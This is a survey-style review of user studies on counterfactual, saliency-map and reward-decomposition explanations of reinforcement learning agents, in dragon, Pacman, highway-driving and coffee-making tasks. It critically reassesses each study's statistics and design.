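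Q is the average score of the states found through that action so far. N(n) counts the visits to the state, and N(n, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant C sets how much this matters. After 300 rounds, the software compares the states it has found using

L = αR + βF + γS,

where A is the series of actions that leads to a state and lower values of all three quantities are better:

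- R is the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F is 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions. If it would take the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.5, F is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- S is the share of ten simulated repeats in which the agent does not choose a′ at the end. It matters because the surroundings may change on the way.

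The second quantity helps prevent misleading examples. Suppose an agent could open a door with a red or a blue key but nearly always fetches the blue one. A picture of it carrying the red key to the door would show a possible situation but misrepresent the agent's usual behavior.

The method also discards any state in which the agent would not choose a′. If the agent is very unlikely to reach a suitable state, the search may find nothing. The search found nothing in 123 of 500 test cases, and in 80 of those 123, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

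Participants watched an agent that had to shoot a dragon on a five-by-five grid. The agent needs a clear line to the dragon along a row or column, which trees or walls can block. It can walk around an obstacle or chop it down, and walls are harder to remove than trees. An example screen in Gajcin and Dusparic's 2023 preprint of *RACCER* shows a state in which the agent moves up, next to one in which it would chop and another in which it would shoot.

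Each participant studied ten such examples for one agent, predicted its action in ten new states without explanations, and then did the same for a second agent with different preferences. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people through the online research platform Prolific. After attention checks, 63 people remained in the RACCER group and 58 in the group that saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL, the image-generating method of Huber and colleagues.

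The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of actions correctly, compared with 70.94% in the other group (p = 0.0185, one-sided). Over 20 predictions, this is a difference of about one correct answer (author's arithmetic). Both groups received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either method was better than no explanation. Someone who has read the game's simple rules can already guess that the agent will shoot when it has a clear line to the dragon.

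The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Gajcin and Dusparic attribute it to counterfactuals that suit step-by-step tasks. But all of RACCER's counterfactuals passed the validity check, against 58% of the comparison method's in this game, so false captions may have misled the comparison group. A fairer test of reachability would compare two sets of true captions, only one of which showed states the agent could easily reach.

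After making their predictions, participants said which agent they would use if they wanted to keep costs low and which if they wanted to finish quickly. One agent avoided the cost of chopping through walls, and the other chopped through them to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the comparison group 58.62% (p = 0.6509), both close to the 50% expected from guessing. People could therefore predict most individual actions without knowing what distinguished the two agents. The agents differed mainly when they met a wall, so the right prediction was presumably the same for both in many test states.

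### When explanations leave predictions no better

The average scores in these experiments combine easy and difficult situations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of an experiment with 124 people separately for each situation, and they vary widely. The participants were recruited at Oregon State University and had never taken an AI course. At each of 14 decision points in a purpose-built strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. Participants predicted its target before seeing its choice or any explanation.

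A control group saw only what the agent did. Another group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. The software made these maps by changing one detail at a time, such as turning a friendly object into an enemy, and measuring how much the estimates shifted. Each change was an intervention, but the maps showed participants only where the agent was sensitive, not what it would have done after the change.

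A third group saw reward bars. The agent estimated an action's total future reward, Q(s, a), by adding six separate estimates, such as the reward for destroying enemy forts and the penalty for damaging friendly ones. Each estimate had its own bar, so people could compare the expected rewards and penalties of two actions. The fourth group saw both the maps and the bars.

At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. At the points where the agent's choice seemed counterintuitive, no group scored above 25%, the rate expected from guessing. In one of these cases, the agent faced several similar enemies and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest, and everyone in the group that saw only reward bars predicted incorrectly.

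At three other points, the group with both explanations had the lowest score and the control group had the highest. One control participant simply predicted, correctly, that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also had 17 timeouts, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined. No group improved over the 14 predictions.

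Yet when participants described how the agent made decisions, those who had seen both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Only eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, pointed out a subtle defect in the agent's estimates. The agent sometimes attacked at random during training, so it learned to include penalties for hitting its own side in its estimates. The estimates still included these penalties after training, when the agent no longer attacked at random. A prediction score alone would not have measured this kind of understanding, which a developer might value more than a correct guess about the next target.

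The results show that an explanation can help at some moments and get in the way at others, even with the same agent. The poor predictions don't show that maps and bars are worse than causal or counterfactual explanations. Anderson and colleagues (2020) point out that their participants could predict any possible action, while those in the study by Madumal and colleagues chose from a short list. The games and agents were also different.

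### Choosing what to show from what people expect

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) estimate in advance which situations people will find hard, based on what a person is likely to believe about a robot. They also use these likely beliefs to choose demonstrations. Participants see the robot's real behavior, and the counterfactuals are the paths that the software predicts they would have expected instead.

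Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behavior. In one example, a delivery robot can cross mud or drive around it, and crossing the mud is as bad for the robot as taking m extra steps. The robot first makes a detour of two extra steps, so an observer can infer that m is at least 2, but it could be 3 or 20. An observer who now thinks that mud is terrible will expect the robot to avoid it even when the detour takes four extra steps. For this robot m is 3, so it drives straight through, and the surprised observer learns that m is at most 4.

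A standard method would overlook this expectation. To generate alternatives, it changes one action on the robot's path and then lets the robot continue as usual. One such path first avoids the mud and later drives through it, which makes no sense under any of the rewards possible in this example. Lee and colleagues instead generate complete paths that would be sensible if the robot had the rewards that the person imagines. Each comparison gives the condition

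w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0,

where w lists the rewards for mud, recharging and each step, and the two μ terms count how often these occur on the actual and the expected path. In other words, the robot's path must be at least as good as the expected one under its true rewards. Any w that violates the condition is ruled out.

The software samples several values of w that the person might still believe and works out which path the person would expect under each. It then selects the demonstration that rules out the largest share of the remaining values, updates its model of the person's beliefs and repeats the process.

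Lee and colleagues tested what people had learned by asking them to predict the robot's best behavior in new settings. The researchers' estimate of test difficulty matched people's performance and confidence well. Demonstrations chosen using counterfactuals improved predictions on difficult tests but worsened them on easy ones. Introducing the rewards a few at a time had no detectable effect.

Because the demonstrations lowered accuracy on easy tests and raised it on difficult ones, whether they look harmful or useful in a single accuracy score depends on the mix of tests. The difficult cases may matter more to someone supervising a robot, because people relying on common sense are least likely to get them right.

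## Experiments in which people infer a strategy or choose between agents

Participants in Gajcin and Dusparic's dragon game could predict most of an agent's moves without knowing which agent would keep costs low. Other experiments test directly whether people understand an agent's goals. In these experiments, participants say which objects an agent's strategy depends on, which rewards it values most, or which agent they would choose for a particular job. Counterfactual images helped people identify the objects, and videos of counterfactual outcomes may have helped them identify the rewards. The images made no measurable difference when people chose an agent.

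### Translating frames from one action to another

Pacman eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase it. In an example from Huber and colleagues, the agent takes a slow route to a pill in the top right corner. It might be avoiding a ghost, or it might not have found the shortest path. In the counterfactual frame, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the fast route, which suggests that it took the slow route to avoid the ghost.

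The generator that Olson and colleagues built learns only to imitate real frames. Huber and colleagues wanted to use the alternative action directly in training, so they borrowed a technique from image translation, in which a network learns to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras without changing the background. They grouped frames by the agent's action instead of by animal, so frames in which the agent goes left form one "action domain", frames in which it goes right form another, and so on for its five actions. The network makes a counterfactual frame by translating a frame from one domain to another, such as from "left" to "right".

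The researchers used StarGAN, an existing design in which a single generator G handles all the domains. G receives a frame s and the alternative action a′, and draws a new frame, G(s, a′). A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether a frame is real and which action the agent would take in it. It learns about the actions from real frames labeled with the agent's choices. The generator then tries to minimize

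L_adv + λ_cls L_cls + λ_rec L_rec.

- L_adv is low when the discriminator takes the drawn frame for a real one.
- L_cls is −log D(a′ | G(s, a′)), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that the agent would choose a′ in the new frame. At a probability of 0.9 this is about 0.1, and at 0.1 it is about 2.3.
- L_rec is ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁. The generator translates its own drawing back to the original action a, and this term adds up the pixel differences from the original frame.

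The researchers set λ_cls to 1 and λ_rec to 10. The reconstruction term, weighted by λ_rec, discourages needless changes. If the generator removes a cherry when changing a picture from "left" to "right", it has to put the cherry back in its original place using only the altered picture.

The method needs only frames and the matching actions, not access to the agent's network, but it depends on a good collection of frames. Huber and colleagues recorded 400,000 states per agent and made the agent act at random a fifth of the time so that it reached more varied situations. They then discarded the states with random actions, removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. When they skipped this preparation for one agent, validity fell from 0.59 to 0.45.

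The generator trains against the discriminator's prediction about the agent rather than the agent itself, so a drawing can pass the discriminator without changing the real agent's action. This may be one reason why roughly half of the Pacman captions were false.

### Working out what three Pacman agents care about

Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents on different rewards. When Pacman eats a power pill, the ghosts turn blue for a short time, and Pacman can eat them for a large bonus.

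| Agent | Reward during training | Average points | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | The game's own scoring, which pays most for blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | Only for eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | A small reward for every step without dying to a ghost | 944 | 6,490 |

For each agent, participants saw five frames and the action the agent took in each. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of the HIGHLIGHTS tool that skips similar moments, picked these frames from 50 recorded games. The control group saw only these frames and actions. The other two groups also had a slider under each frame that gradually turned it into a counterfactual, generated by either Olson's method or the new one.

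Participants then chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they chose the object tied to the agent's reward and no other object except Pacman, which was allowed because every agent relies on its own position.

The 30 people in the control group averaged 0.8 points out of 3, the 28 who saw Olson's images averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw the new images averaged 1.65. Someone who picked one object at random from the five other than Pacman would average 0.6 (author's arithmetic), so the control group scored not far above guessing, even though it had seen carefully selected moments.

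The scored question is easier than the one Huber and colleagues set out to study, because participants didn't have to say how an object has to change. They could earn full marks by noticing which object kept changing in the pictures, much as participants in the Space Invaders study could notice the ship that never moved.

### How well the result holds up

Huber and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and used one-tailed tests. With two-tailed tests, the advantage of the new images over no explanation would remain significant (p rises from 0.001 to about 0.002), but their advantage over Olson's images would not (p rises from 0.038 to about 0.08).

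The comparison between Olson's images and the control group is even weaker. The researchers predicted that these images would mislead people, since so many of the captions were false. Their one-sided test of that prediction gave p = 0.953, and a value so close to 1 means that the scores differed in the opposite direction. They conclude in their discussion that even Olson's images improved understanding, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.1 (author's arithmetic), so the data don't establish that claim.

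The exclusions are another problem. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and removed those who wrote nonsense, finished far too quickly or never looked at the counterfactuals. Only the explanation groups had counterfactuals to look at, so careless participants there could be excluded for an extra reason, while similar people in the control group could stay in. The control group lost no one, the group with Olson's images lost two people and the group with the new images lost seven. The paper doesn't break down the seven exclusions by reason.

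People who never moved a slider saw the same material as the control group, so they would probably have scored about 0.8. Adding seven such people back lowers the average for the new images from 1.65 to about 1.45, or to about 1.3 if all seven had scored zero. Both figures are well above the control group's average. Applying the same rough correction to both groups shrinks the lead over Olson's images, which was already doubtful, from 0.47 to 0.30 points (author's arithmetic).

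The groups' different attitudes toward AI are harder to correct for. The group with the new images had the most positive attitude and the control group the least positive, which might have affected how hard people tried. The groups spent similar amounts of time on the tasks, so longer study probably doesn't explain the higher scores. The new images probably did help people identify what mattered to an agent's strategy, but the evidence that they work better than Olson's is weak.

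### Why better understanding did not lead to better choices

The same participants then chose between the agents in pairs, once for points and once for survival. They could look again at the frames, the explanations and their own notes on each agent. Huber and colleagues left out the survival question for the blue-ghost and power-pill agents because the two survived for nearly the same time. That left five questions, so random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

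No group did significantly better than another, and if anything, the people who understood the agents best made slightly worse choices. The one-tailed p-values for the new images were 0.852 against the control group and 0.876 against Olson's images.

Huber and colleagues suggest that participants lacked knowledge of the game rather than of the agents. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points. Here the fear-ghost agent survived about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but earned less than half as many points, because it passed up the large bonuses for eating ghosts.

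A participant who knows each agent's goal exactly but believes that survival brings points would get both survival questions right, get both points questions about the fear-ghost agent wrong, and have to guess on the last question. Their expected score would be 2.5 out of 5, the same as for someone who knows nothing (author's arithmetic).

This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Another group could have read a plain description of each agent's goal before choosing. If they had also done no better than guessing, the problem would have been their knowledge of Pacman.

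The way participants saw the agents may also have mattered. Each set of frames came from that agent's own games, so participants never saw two agents face the same situation. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that separate summaries like these can show moments in which both agents would act alike, or show different parts of the game without showing what the other agent would have done there. Its proposed method for comparing agents, DISAGREEMENTS, finds situations in which two agents would act differently and shows both continuations side by side.

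### Showing where the other action would have led

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adapted DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent. The resulting method, COViz, compares the agent's first choice with its second. It shows a counterfactual outcome rather than a counterfactual state, as in the Pacman images.

The agent drives a green car on a simulated highway. At every step, the software saves the situation and makes the agent take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy until seven steps have passed. The software then restores the saved situation and lets the agent take its preferred action. In the video, a red rectangle starts on top of the green car and moves away from it, showing where the car would have gone. The software runs the alternative in the simulator rather than in a learned world model,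 so model errors cannot distort the result.

After 200 simulated drives, there are far too many pairs of paths for anyone to watch. The software ranks them by

|V(s_chosen) − V(s_other)|,

where the two states are the ends of the two paths and V is the agent's own estimate of the reward still to come. If the agent values the end of its chosen path at 30 and the end of the other at 22, the pair scores 8. Participants saw the four top-ranked pairs for each agent, after the software had removed pairs that overlapped too much.

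The researchers first tried a simpler rule, which picks moments when the agent rates its best action far above the alternative. It failed because the agent then had a strong reason to undo the forced action at once, so the two cars ended up in almost the same place and the video showed almost no difference between them. Amitai and colleagues see this as a general weakness of forcing only one action, and suggest forcing a sequence instead.

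### Combining outcomes with reward bars

A video shows what the second choice leads to, but not why the agent gives it a lower value. Amitai and colleagues therefore combined COViz with reward decomposition, the method behind the reward bars that Anderson and colleagues tested. The highway agents' network has separate outputs for the rewards tied to lane changes, speed and the right-most lane, so each action has three bars that add up to its total value.

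Suppose moving right has bars of 6, 9 and 20, and staying in the lane has bars of 7, 9 and 14. Moving right has the higher total, 35 to 30, entirely because of the right-lane reward, shown in the third bar. Engineers have to build this split into the agent before training, whereas they can add counterfactual images to a finished agent.

The researchers trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. One agent's rewards for these were 5, 8 and 1, respectively. Participants judged which of two rewards, such as those for speed and lane changes, an agent prioritized. In the first study, each person saw one kind of explanation for all three agents. Of 147 people recruited, 115 remained after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. In the second study, 49 people each saw all three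 kinds of explanation, with a different agent for each.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 31% (27 people) | not tested |
| Outcome videos (COViz) | 42% (30 people) | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% (31 people) | 48% |
| Outcome videos and reward bars | 64% (27 people) | 63% |

In both studies, people scored higher with the combination than with each explanation alone (p < 0.001), although 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked it last. Scores with outcome videos and reward bars did not differ significantly. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice could have raised its scores, but the first study did not have this problem and produced nearly the same scores.

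It is less clear that the outcome videos caused the gain, because the groups also saw different reward bars. The group without videos saw bars only for the action the agent chose, while the combined group also saw bars for its second choice. In the example above, the bars for moving right include a long right-lane bar, but its length could just mean that this reward is easy to collect whatever the agent does. Only a comparison with the second set of bars shows that the agent moved right because of the right-lane reward. A group with both sets of bars and no video would have shown how much the video added.

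Evidence for the outcome videos alone is also limited. Participants who saw them scored 11 percentage points higher than those who saw the summary videos. Amitai and colleagues report one significant comparison with the summary group (p = 0.002), apparently for the combination. However, the test statistic they give would produce a far smaller p-value for groups of that size (this report's calculation), so the figures may come from a comparison with one of the single explanations.

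The success rate expected from guessing is uncertain. The sample question names two rewards, so a guesser would be right half the time, more often than participants were with either explanation alone. Amitai and colleagues write that both explanations beat guessing, which would make sense if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as they could in an earlier study with the same reward settings. A guesser would then be right a third of the time. Participants given both explanations together got more than half right, so they beat guessing in either case.

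The results also depended on the choice of moments. When the researchers repeated the study with randomly sampled moments, all the explanations were useful if the moments were informative, and the explanations did not differ significantly from each other. With less informative moments, people did worse than chance unless they had the combination.

### Reward bars and saliency maps on similar tasks

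*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) is the earlier study with the same reward settings. It tested reward bars without counterfactual outcomes, with 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pacman. Half of the groups saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and half saw randomly sampled moments. In each half, some groups also saw reward bars and others did not.

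Reward bars improved people's judgments of the agents' priorities in both games, with one-tailed p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway game and below 0.001 for Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve judgments overall. The highway participants saw bars for every available action, so they could compare actions, which the bars-only group in the COViz study could not do.

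Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited their task too well. Participants were asked which reward the agent puts first, and the bars are labelled with those rewards. Still, for the Pacman agent that only slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills, average scores ranged from 12% to 31%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

The right answer can also differ from what the reward settings suggest. Normal pills earn little in Pacman, but the maze is full of them, so an agent with ordinary rewards concentrates on pills. Septon and colleagues therefore watched several full games, along with the agents' value estimates, before deciding what each Pacman agent preferred. For the highway agents, the right answers appear to come directly from the reward settings. The bar for a small reward earned at almost every step can be longer than the bar for a large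 but rare one, so a participant could read the bars correctly and still be marked wrong.

Saliency maps helped people much less. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, asked 133 people which objects mattered to three Pacman agents and which agent in a pair would perform better. With moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, people averaged 2.5 points on the object question without maps and 2.55 with them. With randomly sampled moments, they averaged 1.5 without maps and 0.73 with them.

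The selection of moments again made the clearest difference to how often people chose the better agent. Without maps, they chose correctly 70% of the time after seeing the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments and 54% after seeing the random ones (p = 0.014). Adding maps to the random moments raised the score to 65%, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.062). So novices can sometimes choose well between Pacman agents, though this study asked only which agent performed better and didn't contrast survival with points.

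Saliency maps show where an agent looks, but people still have to work out what it does with the information. Some participants in the pilot studies took widely scattered highlights as a sign of a thorough agent, when the agent had not yet learned what to look at. Maps can work better when knowing where the agent looks is enough to answer the question. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, one of which relied on "hint pixels" on the screen. After watching ordinary video, 67.7% thought this agent was following the ball. After seeing the saliency maps, the same share said it was attending to the hint pixels. However, the students watched the same videos twice, and no group had a second viewing without maps, so the repeat viewing may explain some of the change.

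In 2023, Huber and colleagues compared results across studies as percentages of the maximum score: 37% for saliency maps, 50% for their counterfactual images and 60% for reward bars (whose average of 1.65 out of 3 is actually 55%). These percentages can't be used to rank the explanations, because guessing would get a third of the answers right in the reward-bar study and at most about a fifth in the counterfactual study, and the saliency study subtracted points for wrong objects. Comparisons within each study are safer. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV moments, counterfactual images roughly doubled the score for naming the important object, while saliency maps left it almost unchanged.

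## Experiments in which people explain or correct an agent's failure

Two experiments tested whether counterfactual explanations help people diagnose an agent's failures, with very different results. In a study of a coffee-making agent, people who saw generated pictures named the cause of a failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% without the pictures. In a study of highway crashes, people who learned which action would have prevented each crash were no better at diagnosing new crashes than people who did not. Much of the difference in results probably comes from what participants could see when they answered.

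### What DreamerV3 predicts

Singh and colleagues studied a coffee-making agent, a modified DreamerV3 whose world model has six parts. At each step, a sequence model updates a summary of the agent's history using the previous summary, the previous picture code and the last action. The encoder then uses the updated summary and the current picture to produce a new picture code, z.

The dynamics predictor estimates z from the summary alone, without the picture, and training pushes this estimate toward the code that the encoder produces from the real picture. Once the estimates are good, the model can produce an imagined rollout without pictures by repeatedly feeding its estimate back into the sequence model with another action and estimating the next code. A reward predictor estimates the reward for each imagined step, and a continue predictor estimates whether the episode would go on. The sixth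 part, the decoder, can draw any of these steps.

The policy learns from these rollouts. An actor network picks the actions, and a critic network estimates the future reward. Wenninghoff and Schwammberger point out in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* that such an agent's performance depends on the fidelity of its world model as well as on the actor. An agent can therefore fail because its world model was inaccurate during training. In the coffee study, the researchers caused the failures more simply, by changing the environment after training.

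### Playing experience backward

If the agent walks past a stove that the user wanted it to use, Singh and colleagues' second model, the reverse world model, shows how the kitchen would have had to look for the agent to use it.

This reverse model has 25 million parameters, the same number as the ordinary forward world model. To train it, the researchers reversed the order of each recorded sequence and dropped the rewards and the markers that show whether an episode continues. They also shifted the actions by one place, so that each picture is paired with the action that led to it. For example, if the agent stands beside the stove, uses it, and then holds coffee, the model receives the picture with the coffee and the action of using the stove, and learns to predict the picture of the agent beside the stove.

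To build an explanation, the software starts with the action the user wanted and the next state it should have produced. The reverse model works back from that state to an earlier one that could have led to it, and the decoder draws the result.

The reverse model estimates Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each earlier state given the next state and the action. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

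Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · Pr(aₜ | sₜ) · Pr(sₜ).

The first factor is how likely the action was to produce the wanted result from that earlier state. The second is how often the agent took the action there, and the third is how often it was in that state. Only the second factor reflects the agent's behavior, and it covers everything the agent did during training, including before it had learned much. A generated state can therefore be a plausible predecessor even if the fully trained agent would not take the wanted action there.

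Singh and colleagues do not report a validity check like the one Huber and colleagues ran for Pacman, so we don't know how often the policy would take the wanted action in their pictures. False pictures, where the policy would not take that action, are probably not a serious problem in this experiment, because the agents learned their recipes in the unaltered kitchens that the pictures resemble. The check would matter much more for an agent trained in many different kitchens.

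### A kitchen with something out of place

The study used a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft. The agent gathers ingredients on a 15-by-15 grid and then uses kitchen devices to complete a coffee recipe. It sees only a 7-by-4 window around itself. The recipes are deliberately odd, so participants couldn't rely on knowing how people normally make coffee. Some recipes call for lava or for milk straight from a cow, and one uses a stove where another uses a microwave.

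Singh and colleagues trained four agents, each in a kitchen that never changed. Then they altered the kitchens and recorded what the agents did. In one kitchen they removed an object that the recipe didn't need, and in the others they moved, obstructed or removed one that it did.

In a simplified version of the moved-object failure, the agent has always found the stove in the top right corner, but the researchers have moved it to the left wall. The agent collects its ingredients, walks to the top right corner and gets stuck. Someone who sees only the video can tell that something is wrong but has never seen the original kitchen, so they may suspect that the agent is missing an ingredient. Someone who also sees the generated picture will notice a stove in the corner where the snapshot shows bare floor. The video shows a stove by the left wall, so they can infer that the stove has probably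 moved.

The researchers recruited 70 people through Prolific and randomly assigned 37 to an explanation group and 33 to a control group. One of the four snapshots from each video came from the point where the agent left the best route, and the other three came from random points. Only the explanation group saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Both groups named each cause by combining one of four objects with one of four verb phrases.

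| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded object removed | 10 of 37 (27%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Needed object moved | 32 of 37 (86%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Needed object obstructed | 23 of 37 (62%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Needed object removed | 31 of 37 (84%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |
| All answers | 96 of 148 (65%) | 35 of 132 (27%) |

The counts follow from the percentages Singh and colleagues report. They also found that people who saw the pictures gave better ratings for satisfaction, trust and mental workload.

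The two groups took about the same time, 3.55 minutes per failure with the pictures and 3.68 without. The researchers conclude that the pictures added no processing time, which is a little too strong, because the times varied enough that the data are compatible with anything from the pictures saving about 50 seconds to adding about 30. People did take about half a minute longer on average with the pictures when the missing object was one the recipe didn't need, but this difference wasn't significant either.

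### How solid the difference is

The overall comparison treats all 280 answers as independent, although each person gave four. A person's skill at these puzzles or lack of attention affects all four answers, so the reported p-value of less than 0.00001 is too small. The conclusion still holds under the most pessimistic correction, which assumes that each person's four answers carry no more information than one. The comparison would then be roughly 24 of 37 people against 9 of 33, and a chi-squared test would give p of about 0.002.

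The comparisons for single failures don't have this problem, because each person contributes one answer to each. The weakest comparison, for the unneeded object, has a printed p-value of 0.0057, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.007, which would still pass a strict correction for testing four failures. Few user studies of agent explanations have found a difference this large, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

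For the unneeded object, the control group scored no better than guessing, which would have produced about two correct answers among 33 people. Common sense was no help, because a recipe gives no reason to suspect an object that it doesn't use. The agent presumably depended on the object anyway, for instance as a landmark on its learned route. A person could hardly discover such a quirk without an explanation, yet 27 of the 37 people who had the pictures still answered incorrectly.

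Their score of 27% is also close to the 25% people would get if they recognized the right object from the picture and guessed among the four verb phrases. Singh and colleagues don't report scores for objects and phrases separately, so it's unclear whether most participants understood half of the answer or a quarter of them understood all of it.

### Understanding the agent or spotting the difference

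The researchers write that the pictures improved people's understanding of the agent's policy. The experiment supports a narrower claim, mainly because of how they trained the agents.

The researchers deliberately overfitted each agent to a single fixed kitchen, with no moved, blocked or missing objects during training. This is a reasonable way to get agents that fail reliably in a simple game. But the reverse model learned from the same experience, so it could only generate the original kitchen. Because the snapshot shows the altered kitchen and the generated picture shows roughly the original, a participant can find the change by comparing them, without thinking about the agent at all.

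The question also encouraged this approach, because participants had to identify what someone had tampered with in the environment. They didn't have to predict what the agent would do if another object moved, or explain why it depended on a fixed location.

We don't know how much the world model contributed, because the experiment had no third group that saw an ordinary screenshot of the training kitchen next to each snapshot instead of a generated picture. If that group had also answered about 65% correctly, the benefit would have come from having a "before" picture, which any engineer with a copy of the training environment can supply. Generated pictures might still have helped more, because they show the scene from the agent's position and relate to a particular action.

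A warehouse robot that has worked in many layouts has no single "before" picture. The reverse model would have to choose among many earlier states, and the picture it generates might differ from the real scene in ways unrelated to the failure. A related limit, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the reverse model can only be as good as the experience it learned from. They suggest that it may need extra exploration to predict states the agent rarely visits. They also note that world models tend to lose information about parts of the environment that don't matter to the policy. Unusual failures are likely to happen in such places.

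The researchers also picked the snapshot at which the agent went off course and decided which action would have been correct for the software, help that a supervisor might not get. Both groups saw that snapshot, so this didn't bias the comparison, but the pictures would be less useful to someone who first had to find the critical moment in an hour of video.

Singh and colleagues hope that such explanations will let people who can't retrain an agent control it by rearranging its surroundings, but they say they did not study this directly. Participants named the cause of a failure but never tried to fix it. Researchers could fairly easily test whether they can by letting them move one object and then running the agent again.

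### Searching for actions that would have avoided a crash

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) asked people to repair failures. Their method searches for changes to the agent's actions shortly before it failed, without changing its surroundings. The agent drives on a simulated highway and can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or keep going as it was. When it hits another car, the software takes its last five actions and looks for a similar series that would have avoided the crash.

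Every candidate has to pass one test. The software goes back five steps, lets the other cars behave exactly as they did and runs the new actions. If the car still crashes, the candidate is out. The software scores the remaining candidates on four properties:

- **Proximity** measures how far the new actions are from the old ones.
- **Sparsity** counts how many actions changed. On the highway, where actions are either the same or different, this comes to the same thing as proximity.
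- **Stochastic uncertainty** is, despite its name, the share of simulated repeats in which the new actions avoid the crash even though the other cars behave differently.
- **Recency** favors changes shortly before the crash, because people imagining how an accident could have gone differently tend to change the latest events.

The recency score for k actions is

R = Σ i · [aₙ₋ᵢ ≠ a*ₙ₋ᵢ] · 2 / (k(k + 1)),

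where the bracket is 1 if the action i steps before the crash has changed and 0 otherwise. (The printed formula lacks the factor i, but without it the score would ignore timing.) With five actions, a change two steps before the crash scores 0.13 and a change five steps before scores 0.33, and lower is better.

These aims can conflict. Braking a little at the last moment changes only one action but may work only if the car behind also brakes, while slowing down twice is a bigger change and may be safer. The software therefore keeps the scores separate and uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm, with a population of 50 candidates. In each round, the algorithm creates new candidates by mixing and randomly altering existing ones, then ranks old and new together. A candidate gets the top rank if no other candidate is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If only part of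 a rank fits in the next population, the algorithm prefers candidates whose scores differ most from their neighbors'. After five rounds, the user gets a small set of different ways to avoid the crash.

The agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives, and the software found an alternative for 89% of those crashes, with an average of 2.36 alternatives per crash. The best of five simpler methods, which could change only one action, found one for 53%. The software's alternatives avoided a crash in 85% of simulated repeats.

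### No gain from knowing the alternative

Gajcin and Dusparic then divided 60 people from Prolific into two groups. Everyone studied ten crashes with explanations. One group was shown which action to change and what the agent should have done instead, while the comparison group was shown only which action to change. All participants then saw new crashes without explanations. For each, they had to pick the action to change and say what would have prevented the crash. The researchers had chosen crashes that only one alternative series of actions could prevent, and they dropped one of the ten because of a display error.

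| Task on new crashes | Saw the alternative action | Saw only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

With 30 people per group and nine crashes each, these percentages correspond to 115 and 114 correct diagnoses out of 270, and to 46 and 50 correct repairs. People who had seen ten examples of successful repairs were, if anything, slightly worse at making repairs themselves, but they rated the explanations as more useful and reported more confidence.

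The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even if all 270 answers were independent, the true difference in diagnosis could be about 8 percentage points in either direction, and the uncertainty is larger than that because each person gave nine answers. Still, a gain close to the 38 points in the coffee study is very unlikely.

The scores don't show whether the explanations as a whole taught people anything, because no group went without them. Both groups were told which action mattered in ten crashes. They may have learned something useful from that, with the alternative adding nothing further, or they may have learned nothing and relied on what they already knew about driving.

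Gajcin and Dusparic suspect that the task was too complex, since participants had to connect several actions with the movements of several cars. They wonder whether people who know reinforcement learning would do better. Some evidence also suggests that the contrast itself may add little. In a user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and the complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were reasonably sized.

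### Why the two studies disagree

Participants in the coffee study could see the explanation of a failure while they diagnosed it, whereas those in the highway study had to apply what they had learned from ten crashes to different ones. If Gajcin and Dusparic had left the explanations on the screen during the test, the group with the alternatives could have copied the answers and would have scored close to 100%. The coffee participants never had to diagnose a failure without the pictures, and it's quite possible that their advantage would have disappeared if they had.

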